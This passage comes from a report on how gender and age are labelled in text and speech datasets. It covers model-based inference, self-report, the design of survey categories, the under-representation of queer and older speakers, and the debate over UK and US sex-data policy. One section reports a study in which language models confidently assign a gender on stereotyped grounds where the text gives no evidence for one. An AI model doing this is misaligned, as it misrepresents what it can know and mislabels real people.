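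That model, Llama 3.2 3B, misclassified 71% of the women as men and 18% of the men as women. GPT-4o's errors were more balanced between women and men, but it was no more accurate overall, at 61%. Yang and colleagues note that programs usually exceed 80% accuracy on blogs and news articles, and they suggest that formal political speech contains fewer signs of gender. They took their reference labels mostly from the pronouns in Wikipedia articles and used only two values, which they consider accurate for past and present members of the parliament.

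Those models are now old. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested newer ones on three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The boy wrote formally that happiness has many interpretations and that he was content with life but unsure whether he was happy. The 45-year-old wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. Lee first asked each model to match the answers to the writers, and then, in separate sessions, to estimate the writers' ages without any options. In the second column of results, an estimate counts as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

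| Model | Correct matches | Correct estimates of the boy's age |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 33% | – |

The weaker models usually attributed the boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman, and DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the two adults in 90% of trials. The models' explanations mentioned emotional maturity. Even Claude Fable 5, which nearly always matched the writers correctly, could seldom estimate the boy's age without a list of three people to choose from, and a dataset creator labelling thousands of unknown authors has no such list.

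Lee chose only three texts, all of which go against stereotype, so the percentages don't measure how often models misjudge people in general. They show that several current models can mistake a teenager for an adult when the teenager writes formally for a teacher. A reminder that writers adapt to their audience helped two of the models and had no detectable effect on the three weakest.

The creator also cannot use a model's stated confidence to discard the bad labels. For five of the six models, answers with higher confidence were no more likely to be correct. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88%, but 23% of its matches were right, while Claude Fable 5's averaged 67% and 94% of its matches were right.

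Some models will also supply a label when the text offers no evidence for one. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked for the writer's likely gender and other traits. They considered declining to be the right response. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named a gender almost every time, usually "male", while GPT-5 almost always declined. In the cruise example, one model chose "female" because it associated women with planning ahead. An instruction that encouraged models to decline greatly reduced the guessing, so anyone labelling with a model should at least allow "unknown" as an answer and check that the model sometimes gives it.

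Models that can browse the web can infer a person's demographics without being given any of their text. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and o3 on the Twitter usernames of 1,384 people who had stated their gender and age in a survey. The models inferred gender most reliably of the four traits tested, although o3 was better at recognising men than women.

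The researchers also set up 48 invented accounts, 21 of which the platform suspended. For the suspended accounts, the models could see only a name and a picture, but they guessed gender about as accurately as they did for the active accounts. Alizadeh and colleagues infer that the models relied mainly on first and last names. The trial was small, but if they are right, a label that seems to come from a person's writing may actually come from their name, and so have the same weakness with names like Wei.

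Writing is also becoming a less reliable guide to who wrote it, because many people now use a language model to correct or rephrase their text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had models rewrite texts by people of known gender and then ran gender classifiers on the results. The classifiers labelled the rewritten texts "male" more often than they should have. The effect was small, but it means that a classifier tested on older, unassisted writing may do worse on new text.

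### Self-report

Asking people is the only dependable way to find out that someone is non-binary, but it can still produce wrong or missing labels.

One reason self-reported labels can be wrong is the form people fill in. Flekova and colleagues took their users from a collection that Burger and colleagues had built in 2011 by following links from Twitter accounts to blogs, on platforms that required users to state a gender. Larson criticises such studies for not reporting which options people had or, where the question was optional, how many left it blank. If the only options were male and female, as Larson suspects, a non-binary blogger had to pick one, which would produce a wrong label, or give up on having a blog. The answer key would also be binary, so the study's accuracy figures could not include any errors about non-binary people.

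Non-response is probably a bigger problem than false answers. Only 14% of the authors whom Lockhart and colleagues emailed took part in their survey, and 628 of those who did gave no gender. A tool that guesses ethnicity from names was wrong about 51% of these 628, compared with 14% of respondents overall. Someone who drops everyone without a gender label may therefore change the ethnic make-up of a dataset without noticing.

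*TweetGenie* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and Meder, 2014) shows how non-response can make a system seem more accurate than it is. On the TweetGenie website, which hosted the Dutch guessing game, visitors could enter a Twitter account, see the program's guess at the user's gender and age, and say whether it was right. The program guessed gender correctly for 94% of accounts with reliable feedback, but for only 82% of a random sample of 50 accounts that visitors had entered, with or without feedback. The accounts with feedback more often belonged to older people and to men. Fifty accounts is a small sample, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any accuracy figure based on volunteers.

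Filling in missing answers with guesses from names brings back the errors that self-report was supposed to avoid. It is better to keep "no answer" as a separate value and state how many people chose it.

Deliberately false answers seem to be rare, at least where people have little reason to lie. The TweetGenie researchers checked the feedback on 150 accounts against the users' profiles and judged 4% of it to be false, through mischief or carelessness. Lockhart and colleagues discarded the answers of 16 out of 19,924 people because they contained insults or jokes, such as giving their gender as "Apache helicopter". Their survey was not anonymous, which they think kept the number down, so an anonymous form may attract more.

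Researchers should use such checks cautiously. An insult in the gender box is easy to recognise, but checking the TweetGenie data meant judging whether an answer looked plausible for the person in the profile. A transgender woman who truthfully answers "female" could fail that check if her old photos are still online. Rejecting her answer would replace her correct label with a wrong one based on how others perceive her.

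## Choosing gender categories

People can report their gender accurately only if the form allows their answer, and most forms allow only two. The UK Government Statistical Service's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026) covers 101 active British surveys. Of their questions on sex, 71 offered only "female" and "male", six offered similar pairs such as "men" and "women", and 13 offered further options such as "intersex", "non-binary" or "in another way".

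Research on language technology also tends to treat gender as binary. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024), in *Beyond the binary*, reviewed 107 papers on sex or gender from Interspeech, a speech technology conference, and found that 86% treated gender as binary, mostly because the datasets did. In research on text, Devinney and colleagues found a binary model in 93.6% of the papers they collected in 2020 and in 82% of a second batch from 2020 and 2021. One team in their survey kept two values "to be compatible with existing datasets". Each dataset built for this reason adds to the binary datasets that later teams have to match.

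### Six ways to ask

Robin, an invented speaker, is about to record his voice for a speech dataset. Doctors recorded Robin as female at birth. He now describes himself as a non-binary trans man, which for him means he is a man but not only a man. He takes testosterone and has a low voice. The table shows how he would appear under six designs.

| Design | Robin's record | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
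| Male or female | Male or female, depending on how he reads the question | That he is non-binary and trans |
| Male, female or other | Any of the three | "Other" hides that he is a man; "male" hides that he is non-binary |
| Longer list, one choice | Male, transgender or non-binary | The two he did not choose |
| Longer list, several choices | Male, transgender and non-binary | Little about Robin, but researchers must decide which group to count him in |
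| Free text | "Non-binary trans man" | Nothing, until someone sorts the answers into groups |
| Sex at birth, then current gender | Female, then man or non-binary | Part of his gender, if he can give only one answer |

A record that allows only M or F is the hardest to interpret. Robin, a trans man, might choose M because he is a man, or F because he assumed the researchers wanted his sex at birth, and nobody reading the dataset could tell which question he had answered. An "other" option would let him avoid both, but he would then share a category with people who have no gender, people who object to the question and people who ticked the wrong box.

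Longer lists can also cause problems. Casual Conversations V2 asks each speaker to pick one of "cis man", "cis woman", "transgender man", "transgender woman" and "non-binary", with no option for just "man". The Government Statistical Service reports that some people stop calling themselves transgender once they have a Gender Recognition Certificate, the document that changes a person's legal sex in the UK. A man in that position would have to choose between "cis man", which is false, and "transgender man", which he no longer calls himself. Common Voice lists "transgender" alongside "male/masculine" and "female/feminine", which, as Sheppard and colleagues point out, could imply that transgender men are not men. It also makes the counts inaccurate, because a trans woman can be counted as either transgender or female, but not both.

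Letting people tick several boxes solves this. The Gender Census (2026), a volunteer-run survey of people who don't fit solely into "woman" or "man", offered 18 terms in random order, let participants tick as many as they liked and added ten boxes for other words. It collected 55,795 usable responses, which shows that the format works with large numbers of motivated people. Because participants found the survey through social media and word of mouth, it can't show how common any identity is. Overlapping groups also make the analysis harder, since anyone comparing error rates has to decide whether Robin's recordings count towards the men, the non-binary speakers or both.

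With a free-text question, researchers still have to choose gender categories, but they can do so after collecting the answers. Robin can write "non-binary trans man", which is how he describes himself, but a researcher with 5,000 answers has to decide which ones to group together. If the researcher then sorts everyone into male, female and other and deletes the original answers, the dataset contains no more detail about Robin's gender than if he had been given only those three options.

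Asking about sex at birth and current gender separately is common in official statistics. The Government Statistical Service found ten recent censuses that asked about gender identity or a related concept such as trans status, seven in a question separate from sex and three by adding options to a single question. Its draft wording for the UK, in the *Gender identity data harmonised standard*, asks whether the gender people identify with is the same as their sex registered at birth, and gives those who answer "no" a box to write in. Robin could write his full description there. But the two answers together would reveal that he is transgender, which neither "female" nor "man" would do alone.

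Asking for people's pronouns is not a reliable substitute for asking their gender. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 19 non-binary people. Sixteen used "they", five "she", three "he" and one "xe", and six of the 19 used more than one set. A researcher who took "she" to mean "woman" would have misgendered some of them.

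### Lists in other cultures

Dev and colleagues warn that a framework built on English terms and Western ideas cannot accurately describe many identities elsewhere. For example, one concern in their survey was that translation software turns *kathoey*, an accepted term in Thailand, into "ladyboy", which is derogatory in English.

It is also unclear which box a *kathoey* speaker should tick on an English form. Dev and colleagues describe the word as a term for trans people. Cao and Daumé list it among identities outside the male/female binary, alongside the *hijra* of the Indian subcontinent and the *fa'afafine* of Samoa. From the Common Voice list, a researcher would choose "transgender" under the first description and "non-binary" under the second. Some speakers might prefer "female/feminine".

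Cultures divide gender into different categories, so translating "non-binary" into Thai would not be enough. A dataset that covers several countries needs options that local people have helped to write, as well as a text box. If the researchers later merge the answers into international categories, they should keep the local terms so that others can see which ones each category includes.

### What speech datasets offer

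Sheppard and colleagues audited six English speech datasets that developers are likely to use for fairness tests, and two that researchers had made with queer speakers. They use "queer" as an umbrella term for LGBTQIA+ people. They could measure queer representation only through gender, because speech datasets seldom record sexual orientation. The table converts their percentages into numbers of people.

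| Dataset | Speakers | Published gender field | Queer speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 94,911 | List, one choice | 0 |
| Casual Conversations V2 | about 5,567 | List, one choice | about 80 (1.44%) |
| Fairspeech | 593 | Two values | 0 |
| Edinburgh Accents | 122 | Free text | 1 (0.82%) |
| English Dialects | 120 | Two values | 0 |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Two values | 0 |
| Palette of Transmasculine Voices | 20 | Free text | 9 (45%) |
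| Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech | 14 | Free text | 14 (100%) |

The first six datasets contain about 101,000 speakers, of whom 81 are identifiably transgender or non-binary. All but one of the 81 are in Casual Conversations V2. Sheppard and colleagues consider this too few to measure unequal performance robustly, and comparing trans men, trans women and non-binary speakers would require dividing the 80 into smaller groups.

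The datasets have no speakers labelled non-binary, but for different reasons. L2-ARCTIC and English Dialects allow only the labels male and female, so they could include non-binary speakers without anyone knowing. Fairspeech did have non-binary speakers, but its creators removed them because there were too few recordings. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* that they did so "to not show skewed results", but they don't say how many people they left out.

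An error rate based on a handful of speakers can mislead, but Veliche and colleagues applied this caution unevenly. They left out speakers aged 66 and over for the same reason, yet kept 17 Middle Eastern or North African speakers and 22 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander speakers, and published error rates for both groups. They could have released the non-binary speakers' recordings, with those speakers' consent, without calculating an error rate. Another team could then have combined them with recordings from elsewhere.

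The zero for Common Voice has a more complicated history. The Mozilla Foundation's *Expanding gender options on Common Voice* explains that the project originally offered "male", "female" and "other", partly to match other datasets and partly for safety, since some contributors live where gender-diverse people face discrimination or violence. In early 2024 it renamed the field "Sex or Gender" and offered six options: "female/feminine", "male/masculine", "intersex", "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish to say". The project reset everyone who had chosen "other" to "no information" because it did not want to assume why they had chosen it.

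That was considerate towards the contributors, but it removed the only label that had distinguished them. The test in which every speech model did worse for speakers labelled "other" used a release from before the change. Researchers could repeat it on a later release only if enough of those speakers had chosen a new label in their profiles. The audit used a later release, so its count of zero does not mean that non-binary people never contributed. Sanchez and colleagues report a small percentage of trans, non-binary or intersex voices in Common Voice, which suggests that the count depends on the release or language.

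The new "Sex or Gender" field also combines two questions, so a contributor who answers "female/feminine" could be referring to sex or gender. Yet Mozilla's explanation distinguishes the two and notes that researchers understand the effect of sex on the voice better than the effect of gender identity. Mozilla also says the tags are not mutually exclusive, but the form lets people choose only one.

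### Four tensions

Sheppard and colleagues explain the low numbers by four tensions between the way AI researchers usually collect data and what queer speakers may need.

The first tension is between scaling and inclusion. Anyone with a microphone and an internet connection can contribute to Common Voice, which has 778 times as many speakers as Edinburgh Accents. Yet Edinburgh Accents has one identifiable queer speaker and Common Voice has none. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that openness and size do not guarantee that small or stigmatised groups are represented, partly because people take a risk when they identify themselves publicly. The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because Common Voice had erased its "other" labels, its gender question is optional, and a difference of one speaker could easily be chance.

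Efficiency also conflicts with engagement, because building trust with a community takes longer than crowdsourcing. The creators of the two queer datasets belong to the community and, after an ethics review, recruited 14 and 20 speakers through social media and personal contacts. Of the other six datasets, only Edinburgh Accents has a published statement about ethics review, although Sheppard and colleagues caution that a company may have reviewed a project internally without saying so.

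Open access, which AI researchers value, conflicts with speakers' control over their own voices. Sheppard and colleagues cite interviews in which trans and non-binary users of assistants such as Siri and Alexa expressed little trust in the ethics and motives of the companies behind them. The creator of Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech therefore restricts access to it.

The last tension is between static categories and fluid identities. Participants in the Palette of Transmasculine Voices described themselves with combinations of "trans", "non-binary" and masculine terms, as Robin does, which a single-choice list cannot record. Sheppard and colleagues question whether speech datasets need strict gender categories at all, since labelled queer voices could help someone build a program to detect queer speakers. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint that there are too few identifiable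 queer speakers to measure unequal performance, because a fairness test needs some way of grouping speakers, even if the groups overlap and only the testers can see them.

Sheppard and colleagues derived these tensions from the datasets' documentation and earlier research, and they call for future work with queer speakers themselves. The four tensions are best read as hypotheses about why people stay away. Only the first and last closely concern the wording of the gender question, so a dataset creator who only adds "non-binary" to the form is unlikely to attract many more non-binary speakers.

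### The case for more categories

The simplest argument for offering more than two gender categories is accuracy. If a gender field accepts only "male" and "female", every label it holds for a non-binary person is wrong, even if the person answered honestly.

The second argument is respect. Dev and colleagues point out that a program that makes non-binary users choose between "male" and "female" forces them to misgender themselves. Their 19 respondents tried three language tools, including machine translation, and for each tool more than 84% of them could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people. The respondents all knew something about AI, and 17 of them were white, so their answers show what kinds of harm are possible but not how common those harms are.

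Asking about gender respectfully also affects who takes part. Sanchez and colleagues note that platforms such as Prolific, where researchers recruit paid participants, have required people to give their sex as male or female. Prolific took this from official documents, although Australia, Germany, India and other countries allow a third marker on such documents. People who can't answer truthfully may leave before they reach the researcher's own form, even if it has a better question.

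The third argument is that some errors go undetected unless the data cover more than two genders. Cao and Daumé demonstrated this in 2019 with coreference resolution, which means working out which words in a text refer to the same person. They collected 95 documents, including Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. Of the pronouns in them, 27% were forms of "he", 20% forms of "she", 35% forms of "they" and 18% neopronouns, newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze".

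The best of five systems had an F1 score of 34 out of 100 on this collection, while one of the five had scored 60 on a standard test. Differences in the kinds of text may explain part of the gap, so Cao and Daumé also measured how many pronouns each system detected, whether or not it linked them to the right person. Every system detected at least 95% of "he" and "she". On average, the systems detected about 90% of "they" but only 13% of neopronouns, and two detected no neopronouns. A test collection with only "he" and "she" would not have revealed this problem.

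Dev and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, a language model from 2018. They gave it short texts about someone with a unisex name. The first sentence included the person's pronoun (for example, the person went to the hospital for "their" appointment), and BERT had to fill in the missing pronoun in the next sentence. It chose correctly 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she", 52% for "they" and never for "xe" or "ze".

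These systems are old, and newer ones may handle pronouns much better. Both studies also concern the people mentioned in a text rather than its writer, so they support wider labels only by analogy. The Common Voice result for speakers labelled "other" is more direct evidence, but the groups were very small.

Dev and colleagues also warn against treating all non-binary genders as one third category. Some of their respondents considered this harmful, and it can also mislead researchers. A speech recogniser might work well for non-binary speakers with high voices and badly for those with low voices, but an average for the whole group would hide the difference. With 80 speakers, the researchers may have to combine these genders, but they can keep the more detailed answers for later use.

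### The case for two values or for recording sex

A column with two values may record either gender or sex at birth. People often propose these options together, but they affect transgender people differently. For example, a transgender man is "male" in a column for gender and "female" in a column for sex at birth.

The best scientific reason to record sex is that bodies affect voices. Sanchez and colleagues explain that people who have gone through a testosterone puberty tend to have longer, thicker vocal cords and speak at lower frequencies. *FairLENS* (2024), a speech fairness dataset with more than 2,300 participants, records sex because differences in average voice frequency and pronunciation habits may affect how well a system recognises men's and women's speech.

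Sex at birth and gender are both good guides to vocal anatomy for most speakers, but the two differ for people like Robin. Sanchez and colleagues say that people who have had a testosterone puberty include most cisgender men, some trans women, many trans men and many non-binary people. Recording Robin as female would put a low voice among the women. A researcher interested in pitch can measure it from the recordings, which is more accurate than using either label. Pronunciation habits, the other reason given in *FairLENS*, are at least partly social. Veliche and colleagues likewise attribute the better recognition of women's speech in their data to women speaking in a more standard way.

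Comparability is a stronger reason to keep existing categories in official statistics than in language data. The British census has asked about sex since 1801, and the wording has changed little in recent decades. If a new question measures something different, an apparent change in the population may only reflect the new question. The Government Statistical Service found that British surveys already differ in their definitions, options and guidance, which makes their results harder to compare.

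Language datasets have no such continuous series to protect, because their M and F labels already come from different sources and mean different things. A new dataset that records sex at birth would not match one whose labels came from first names, because Robin would be F in the first and possibly M in the second. Researchers who need continuity with a specific dataset can ask both its original question and a better one, then report how the answers correspond.

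Mistakes can also distort small categories. The Government Statistical Service raises this problem for intersex people, but it applies to any small group. Suppose 10,000 people fill in a form, 50 of them are non-binary, and 1% of the rest tick "non-binary" by accident or because they misunderstand it. The category then contains about 150 people, two-thirds of them by mistake. The same number of mistakes between "male" and "female" would have little effect because those categories are much larger.

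This is a good reason to explain the options clearly and let people check their answers, but not to remove the non-binary option, which would leave all 50 non-binary people with a wrong label or none. But a researcher who only wants to compare men with women loses little accuracy by asking a question with only two options, because 50 people among 10,000 can barely shift the averages.

The remaining concern is that labels can expose contributors. A rare label can identify a person, and Mozilla's original worry about violence was reasonable for a public collection with contributors around the world. For a transgender man or woman, a plain "male" or "female" for current gender is the most discreet label and sex at birth is the least, because anyone who hears Robin's low voice and sees "female" beside it may guess that he is transgender. Safety is therefore a reason to use fewer gender categories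 or offer an easy way to decline, but it is also a reason not to record sex at birth.

### The dispute over official data

Governments are also debating which gender categories to use on their own forms. In February 2024, the British government commissioned an independent review to identify obstacles to accurate data on sex and gender and set out good practice (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, 2024). Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, led the review and published the main report in March 2025.

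The Sullivan Review recommends that questions on sex ask about sex at birth by default and offer only "male" and "female", with a "prefer not to say" option where appropriate. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Widespread loss’ of sex data in gender question confusion* (2025), it also urges public bodies to collect data on gender identity. It objects to questions that mix the two. Sex Matters, a campaign group that supports the review's approach, quotes the review's reasoning in *Putting sex on digital ID updated briefing* (2026) that biological sex is "constant across time and across jurisdictions", unlike legal sex, which a certificate can change.

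The review's criticism of questions that mix sex and gender is sound, and it applies to Common Voice's "Sex or Gender" field. Other recommendations are harder to defend. The University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026) summarises the first peer-reviewed reply, which Jay Todd and Felicity Callard published in February 2026. They argue that the review promotes excluding trans and gender-diverse people from research, disregards the complexity of sex development, and leaves some intersex people without an accurate answer. They also say that it encourages researchers to record sex by observation instead of asking, which could misclassify cisgender people too. In a language dataset, this would replace self-reported labels with perceived ones, whose errors are well documented.

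*Statement on the Sullivan Review*, by the British trans organisation TransActual, also objects on privacy grounds and calls on the government to disregard the recommendations. But Wes Streeting, as health secretary, said that the review would lead to fairer outcomes for everyone, including trans people. The effect depends largely on whether an organisation adopts the whole design. If it asks both questions, Robin's record would contain "female" and his gender in his own words, which is complete but reveals that he is trans. If it asks only the first, the record would omit his gender.

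The recommendations are not binding. In March 2026, a minister said that individual departments were considering them (Home Office, *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*, 2026). The Supreme Court had ruled in April 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, regardless of any certificate a person holds. The Government Statistical Service responded by testing questions on both sex at birth and "certificated" sex. Robin's certificated sex would be male if he had a certificate and female if he did not. As of May 2026, the Service planned to publish a standard for sex that summer and start testing questions on gender identity late in the year. Its standards are voluntary and meant for statistics, so they do not oblige anyone to change a speech or text dataset.

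American policy is more restrictive than the Sullivan Review, which would let agencies ask about both sex and gender identity. Executive Order 14168, signed by President Trump in January 2025, directs federal agencies to offer only "male" and "female" on forms that ask for sex, and not to request gender identity. In September 2026, the administration extended this approach to the census by proposing questions on biological sex for 2030. Davis (2026), in *New US Census Rules May Require Trans Americans to Disclose Birth Sex*, reports the proposal under a headline that warns of "forced outing".

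Australia has moved the other way. *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census* (Mcguirk, 2026) reports that the country's August 2026 census was the first to let people aged 16 and over report a gender different from the one registered at birth. They could answer "man", "woman" or "nonbinary", write in another term, or decline to answer. The government had dropped the question as "divisive" two years earlier, then changed its mind.

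These decisions affect language datasets indirectly. Mozilla followed governments when it first chose its categories. Researchers also need a population figure to judge whether 1.44% is a low share of transgender and non-binary speakers, and countries that don't collect this information won't have one.

### Wording the question

For most datasets, one question about current gender is enough if it accepts several answers. The options could be "woman", "man", "non-binary", a box for another term and "prefer not to say". A respondent could then tick both "man" and "non-binary". The list doesn't need "transgender", because that word describes how a person's gender relates to the sex recorded at birth. Researchers who have a reason to know this can ask in a separate, optional question, and they should explain the reason on the form.

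Researchers studying how testosterone changes the voice should ask speakers about testosterone, because they can't infer it from sex or gender. Researchers who want to compare their speakers with a national population should copy the wording of that country's census, even if they would prefer different wording, and add their own question for anyone the census options leave out.

Researchers should also decide how to group people before they see the results. They might count everyone who ticks "non-binary" only as non-binary, even those who also tick "man" or "woman", or they might count those people in both groups. This choice determines which group averages Robin's recordings affect. If the dataset keeps his original answers in one column and his group in another, a later researcher with a different question can undo the grouping without asking Robin again.

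## Choosing age categories

Most people can state their age as a number, so a form doesn't need a list of options. But dataset creators usually sort the numbers into bands, and where they put the boundaries affects how different the age groups seem.

### Bands with gaps

*The Blog Authorship Corpus*, which Schler, Koppel and colleagues described in 2006, contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 people with blogs on blogger.com in August 2004. The bloggers stated their own gender and age, and each age band has equal numbers of male and female bloggers.

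| Band | Ages | Bloggers |
|---|---|---|
| "10s" | 13–17 | 8,240 |
| "20s" | 23–27 | 8,086 |
| "30s" | 33–47 | 2,994 |

The corpus has nobody aged 18 to 22 or 28 to 32, and nobody over 47. The age bands' names are also misleading, since "20s" covers only half the decade and "30s" includes people aged 47.

The gaps make the groups look more distinct than they are. If slang became slightly rarer with each year of age, a chart of bloggers of every age would show a smooth slope. A chart of this corpus would instead show one cluster of teenagers who use a lot of slang and another of people in their twenties who use less, with nobody in between. A reader could easily conclude that teenagers and adults write in two different ways.

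Gaps between age bands also raise accuracy scores, because they leave out the people who are hardest to classify. Suppose a program's guess is always within two years of a blogger's real age, with each of the five possible answers equally likely. If it sorts people into "under 20" and "20 or over", it never confuses the two younger bands, because it guesses at most 19 for a 17-year-old and at least 21 for a 23-year-old. If the dataset also included equal numbers of people aged 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, the program would put 24% of them on the wrong side of 20.

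Schler and colleagues' program distinguished the "10s" from the "30s", who are at least 16 years apart, more than 96% of the time. However, it often misclassified the "30s" as "20s", and its accuracy across all three bands was about 75%, according to *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015* (Rangel, Celli and colleagues, 2015).

A researcher who wants to find out which words change with age can reasonably leave gaps between age categories, because the contrast is clearer between groups that are far apart. But the resulting accuracy figure doesn't apply to a website whose users include people in those gaps, such as 20-year-olds.

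Even with better age bands, age in the corpus would be tied to generation, because all the blogs come from one period. Someone who was 15 in 2004 is about 37 now, and if she still writes as she did then, a program trained on the corpus may classify her as a teenager.

PAN, a series of text analysis contests, later used the same bands. Its *Author Profiling 2013* (2013) asked teams to predict an author's gender and age band from social media posts in English and Spanish. The best of the 21 English entries got both right for 39% of authors, compared with about 17% for random guesses among the six combinations. So the task was hard even though the data left out people whose ages fell between the bands. The organisers also included authors who pretended to be minors, such as sexual predators in online chats, because police might use author profiling.

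For the 2015 contest, Rangel and colleagues sorted English- and Spanish-speaking Twitter users into 18–24, 25–34, 35–49 and 50 or over. These bands have no gaps and no upper limit, but they exclude minors. The dataset also includes very few older people, which Rangel and colleagues attribute to fewer people over 50 being on Twitter. Only 12 of the 152 English-speaking users in the training data and eight of the 142 in the test data were 50 or over. A program that never answered "50 or over" would lose less than six percentage points of accuracy on age, so the teams had little reason to make their programs work for older users.

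Results from the two contests are hard to compare. The first groups a 26-year-old with 23-year-olds, while the second groups the same person with 34-year-olds, and a program trained on the 2013 bands has no correct label for a 20-year-old. Nguyen and colleagues object more generally that age boundaries in this kind of research are often ad hoc and differ between datasets.

### Bands, exact years and life stages

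Age bands can mislead even if they have no gaps. Suppose a speech dataset uses the bands 18–29, 30–44, 45–64 and 65 or over. Two colleagues aged 29 and 30 would be in different groups, even if they do the same job and talk in much the same way. The oldest group would include both a 65-year-old who retired last month and a 90-year-old.

A single age band for everyone aged 65 and over can hide how poorly a speech recogniser performs for the oldest speakers. Suppose the band has 90 speakers aged 65 to 74, with a word error rate of 8%, and ten speakers over 85, with a rate of 24%. If everyone says the same number of words, the rate for the whole band is 9.6%. This is close to the rate for the younger speakers, so developers could miss the much higher rate for those over 85.

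Open-ended top age bands are also common outside research. In its Signals report on ChatGPT use, OpenAI divides adults under 65 into five bands and puts all other adults into "65+".

Researchers can also record or predict a person's exact age in years, or a life stage such as "pupil", "employed" or "retired". The table shows the label each of the four people in the example would get under each option.

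| What the label records | People aged 29 and 30 | People aged 65 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Age band | Different groups | Same group |
| Exact years | One year apart | 25 years apart |
| Life stage | Same group (employed) | Same group (retired) |

Recording exact ages avoids arbitrary boundaries. If a program guesses 30 for a 29-year-old, it is wrong by one year. A test using age bands that split at 30 would count this as the same mistake as putting that person in the oldest band. Researchers usually report the mean absolute error, the average number of years the guesses are off by. Rangel and colleagues cite a study of Dutch Twitter users with errors of 4.1 to 6.8 years. The main drawback is that exact ages make people easier to identify.

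Life stages come closest to social age and suit questions such as whether people write more formally after they start work. But the stages overlap, since a student may also be a parent and have a job, so the form has to accept several answers. Life stages are a poor choice for testing speech recognition because, as the table shows, "retired" is no better than "65 or over" at distinguishing a 65-year-old's voice from a 90-year-old's.

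The most flexible approach is to ask for the year of birth and record when the person wrote or spoke each item. Researchers can then draw whatever age bands their question needs and publish only those bands to keep the exact years private. If the study concerns life stage, they can ask about that too. They should also check whether any difference between bands remains when the boundaries move by a year or two. For example, if a difference between teenagers and adults disappears when 18-year-olds change groups, it depends on where the boundary was drawn.

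### Why older writers seem younger

Nguyen and colleagues' guessing game with Dutch tweets also tested how well people can judge a writer's age. The table gives the mean absolute error for the players and for a simple program.

| Source of the guess | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average of all players' guesses about a user | 4.8 years |
| Individual players who made at least seven guesses | 5.8 years |
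| Program | 6.1 years |

These averages are mostly about young people. Of the 200 users, 121 were under 20 and only 32 were 40 or over. Errors grew with the user's age, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Players tended to guess too high for the youngest users and too low for users from their late twenties onwards, and the underestimates grew with age. Players also disagreed more about older users.

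Nguyen and colleagues suggest that pressure to conform at work makes it hard to tell the ages of working adults from their writing. Sociolinguists have found that people use the most standard language between about 30 and 55, because this pressure is greatest then, so a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old may write in much the same way. Retired people use more non-standard forms again, but the sample had too few of them to show whether this also happens on Twitter.

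This explains why older users were hard to tell apart, but not fully why players guessed too low. One reason may be that people who are unsure choose an age they think is typical, and many players probably expected Twitter users to be young. The game can't have contributed much to this expectation, even though it revealed the correct age after each guess, because players made fewer than three guesses per session on average and did not improve with practice.

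If the workplace explanation is right, a wide band such as 35–49 does little harm in a study of writing, since there may be few age differences within it to hide. A band that combines working and retired people is harder to justify. The argument also doesn't apply to speech, because voices keep changing with age.

### How few older people the datasets include

Carefully chosen age bands are of little use if hardly anyone falls into the oldest one. In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) support this concern by citing a figure that only five of 92 datasets include people over 65. They cite it when discussing software that estimates a speaker's emotions from their voice, so a reader would naturally assume that the 92 datasets contain speech.

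*Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (Park, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) examined the documentation of 92 datasets of face images. Five explicitly included people over 65, and only one included people over 85. Only 24 gave any information about age, so some of the other 68 may also contain older people. Where datasets had age bands, the older bands were often much wider than the younger ones, and the highest often ended at 50 or below. Some datasets recorded only "young" or "old". Many of the labels were perceived ages, judged by crowdworkers from the photographs.

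In their own experiment, Borre and colleagues asked 12 teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82 to say a neutral sentence in a happy, sad, angry or calm voice, in Danish and English. The emotion software came about equally close to the intended emotion for both age groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such software fails older people either, although with 24 people the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, still lists the study among its sources for the claim that older people's speech is severely underrepresented.

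*From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) examined the Pashto part of Common Voice, which has about 2.4 million clips. People in their twenties and thirties recorded 79% of them, while people aged 60 and over recorded less than 0.1%. The study suggests that crowdsourcing attracts younger people who are already online, and that the imbalance may become permanent unless the organisers seek out older speakers. The age mix may differ in other languages, but any project that recruits only through a website risks the same result.

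*Back to Basics* (2026) reports that working-age adults dominate the standard datasets for general speech recognition. It introduces a test with separate sections for children and older adults, but only in English and Chinese, because good recordings of both groups are scarce in other languages.

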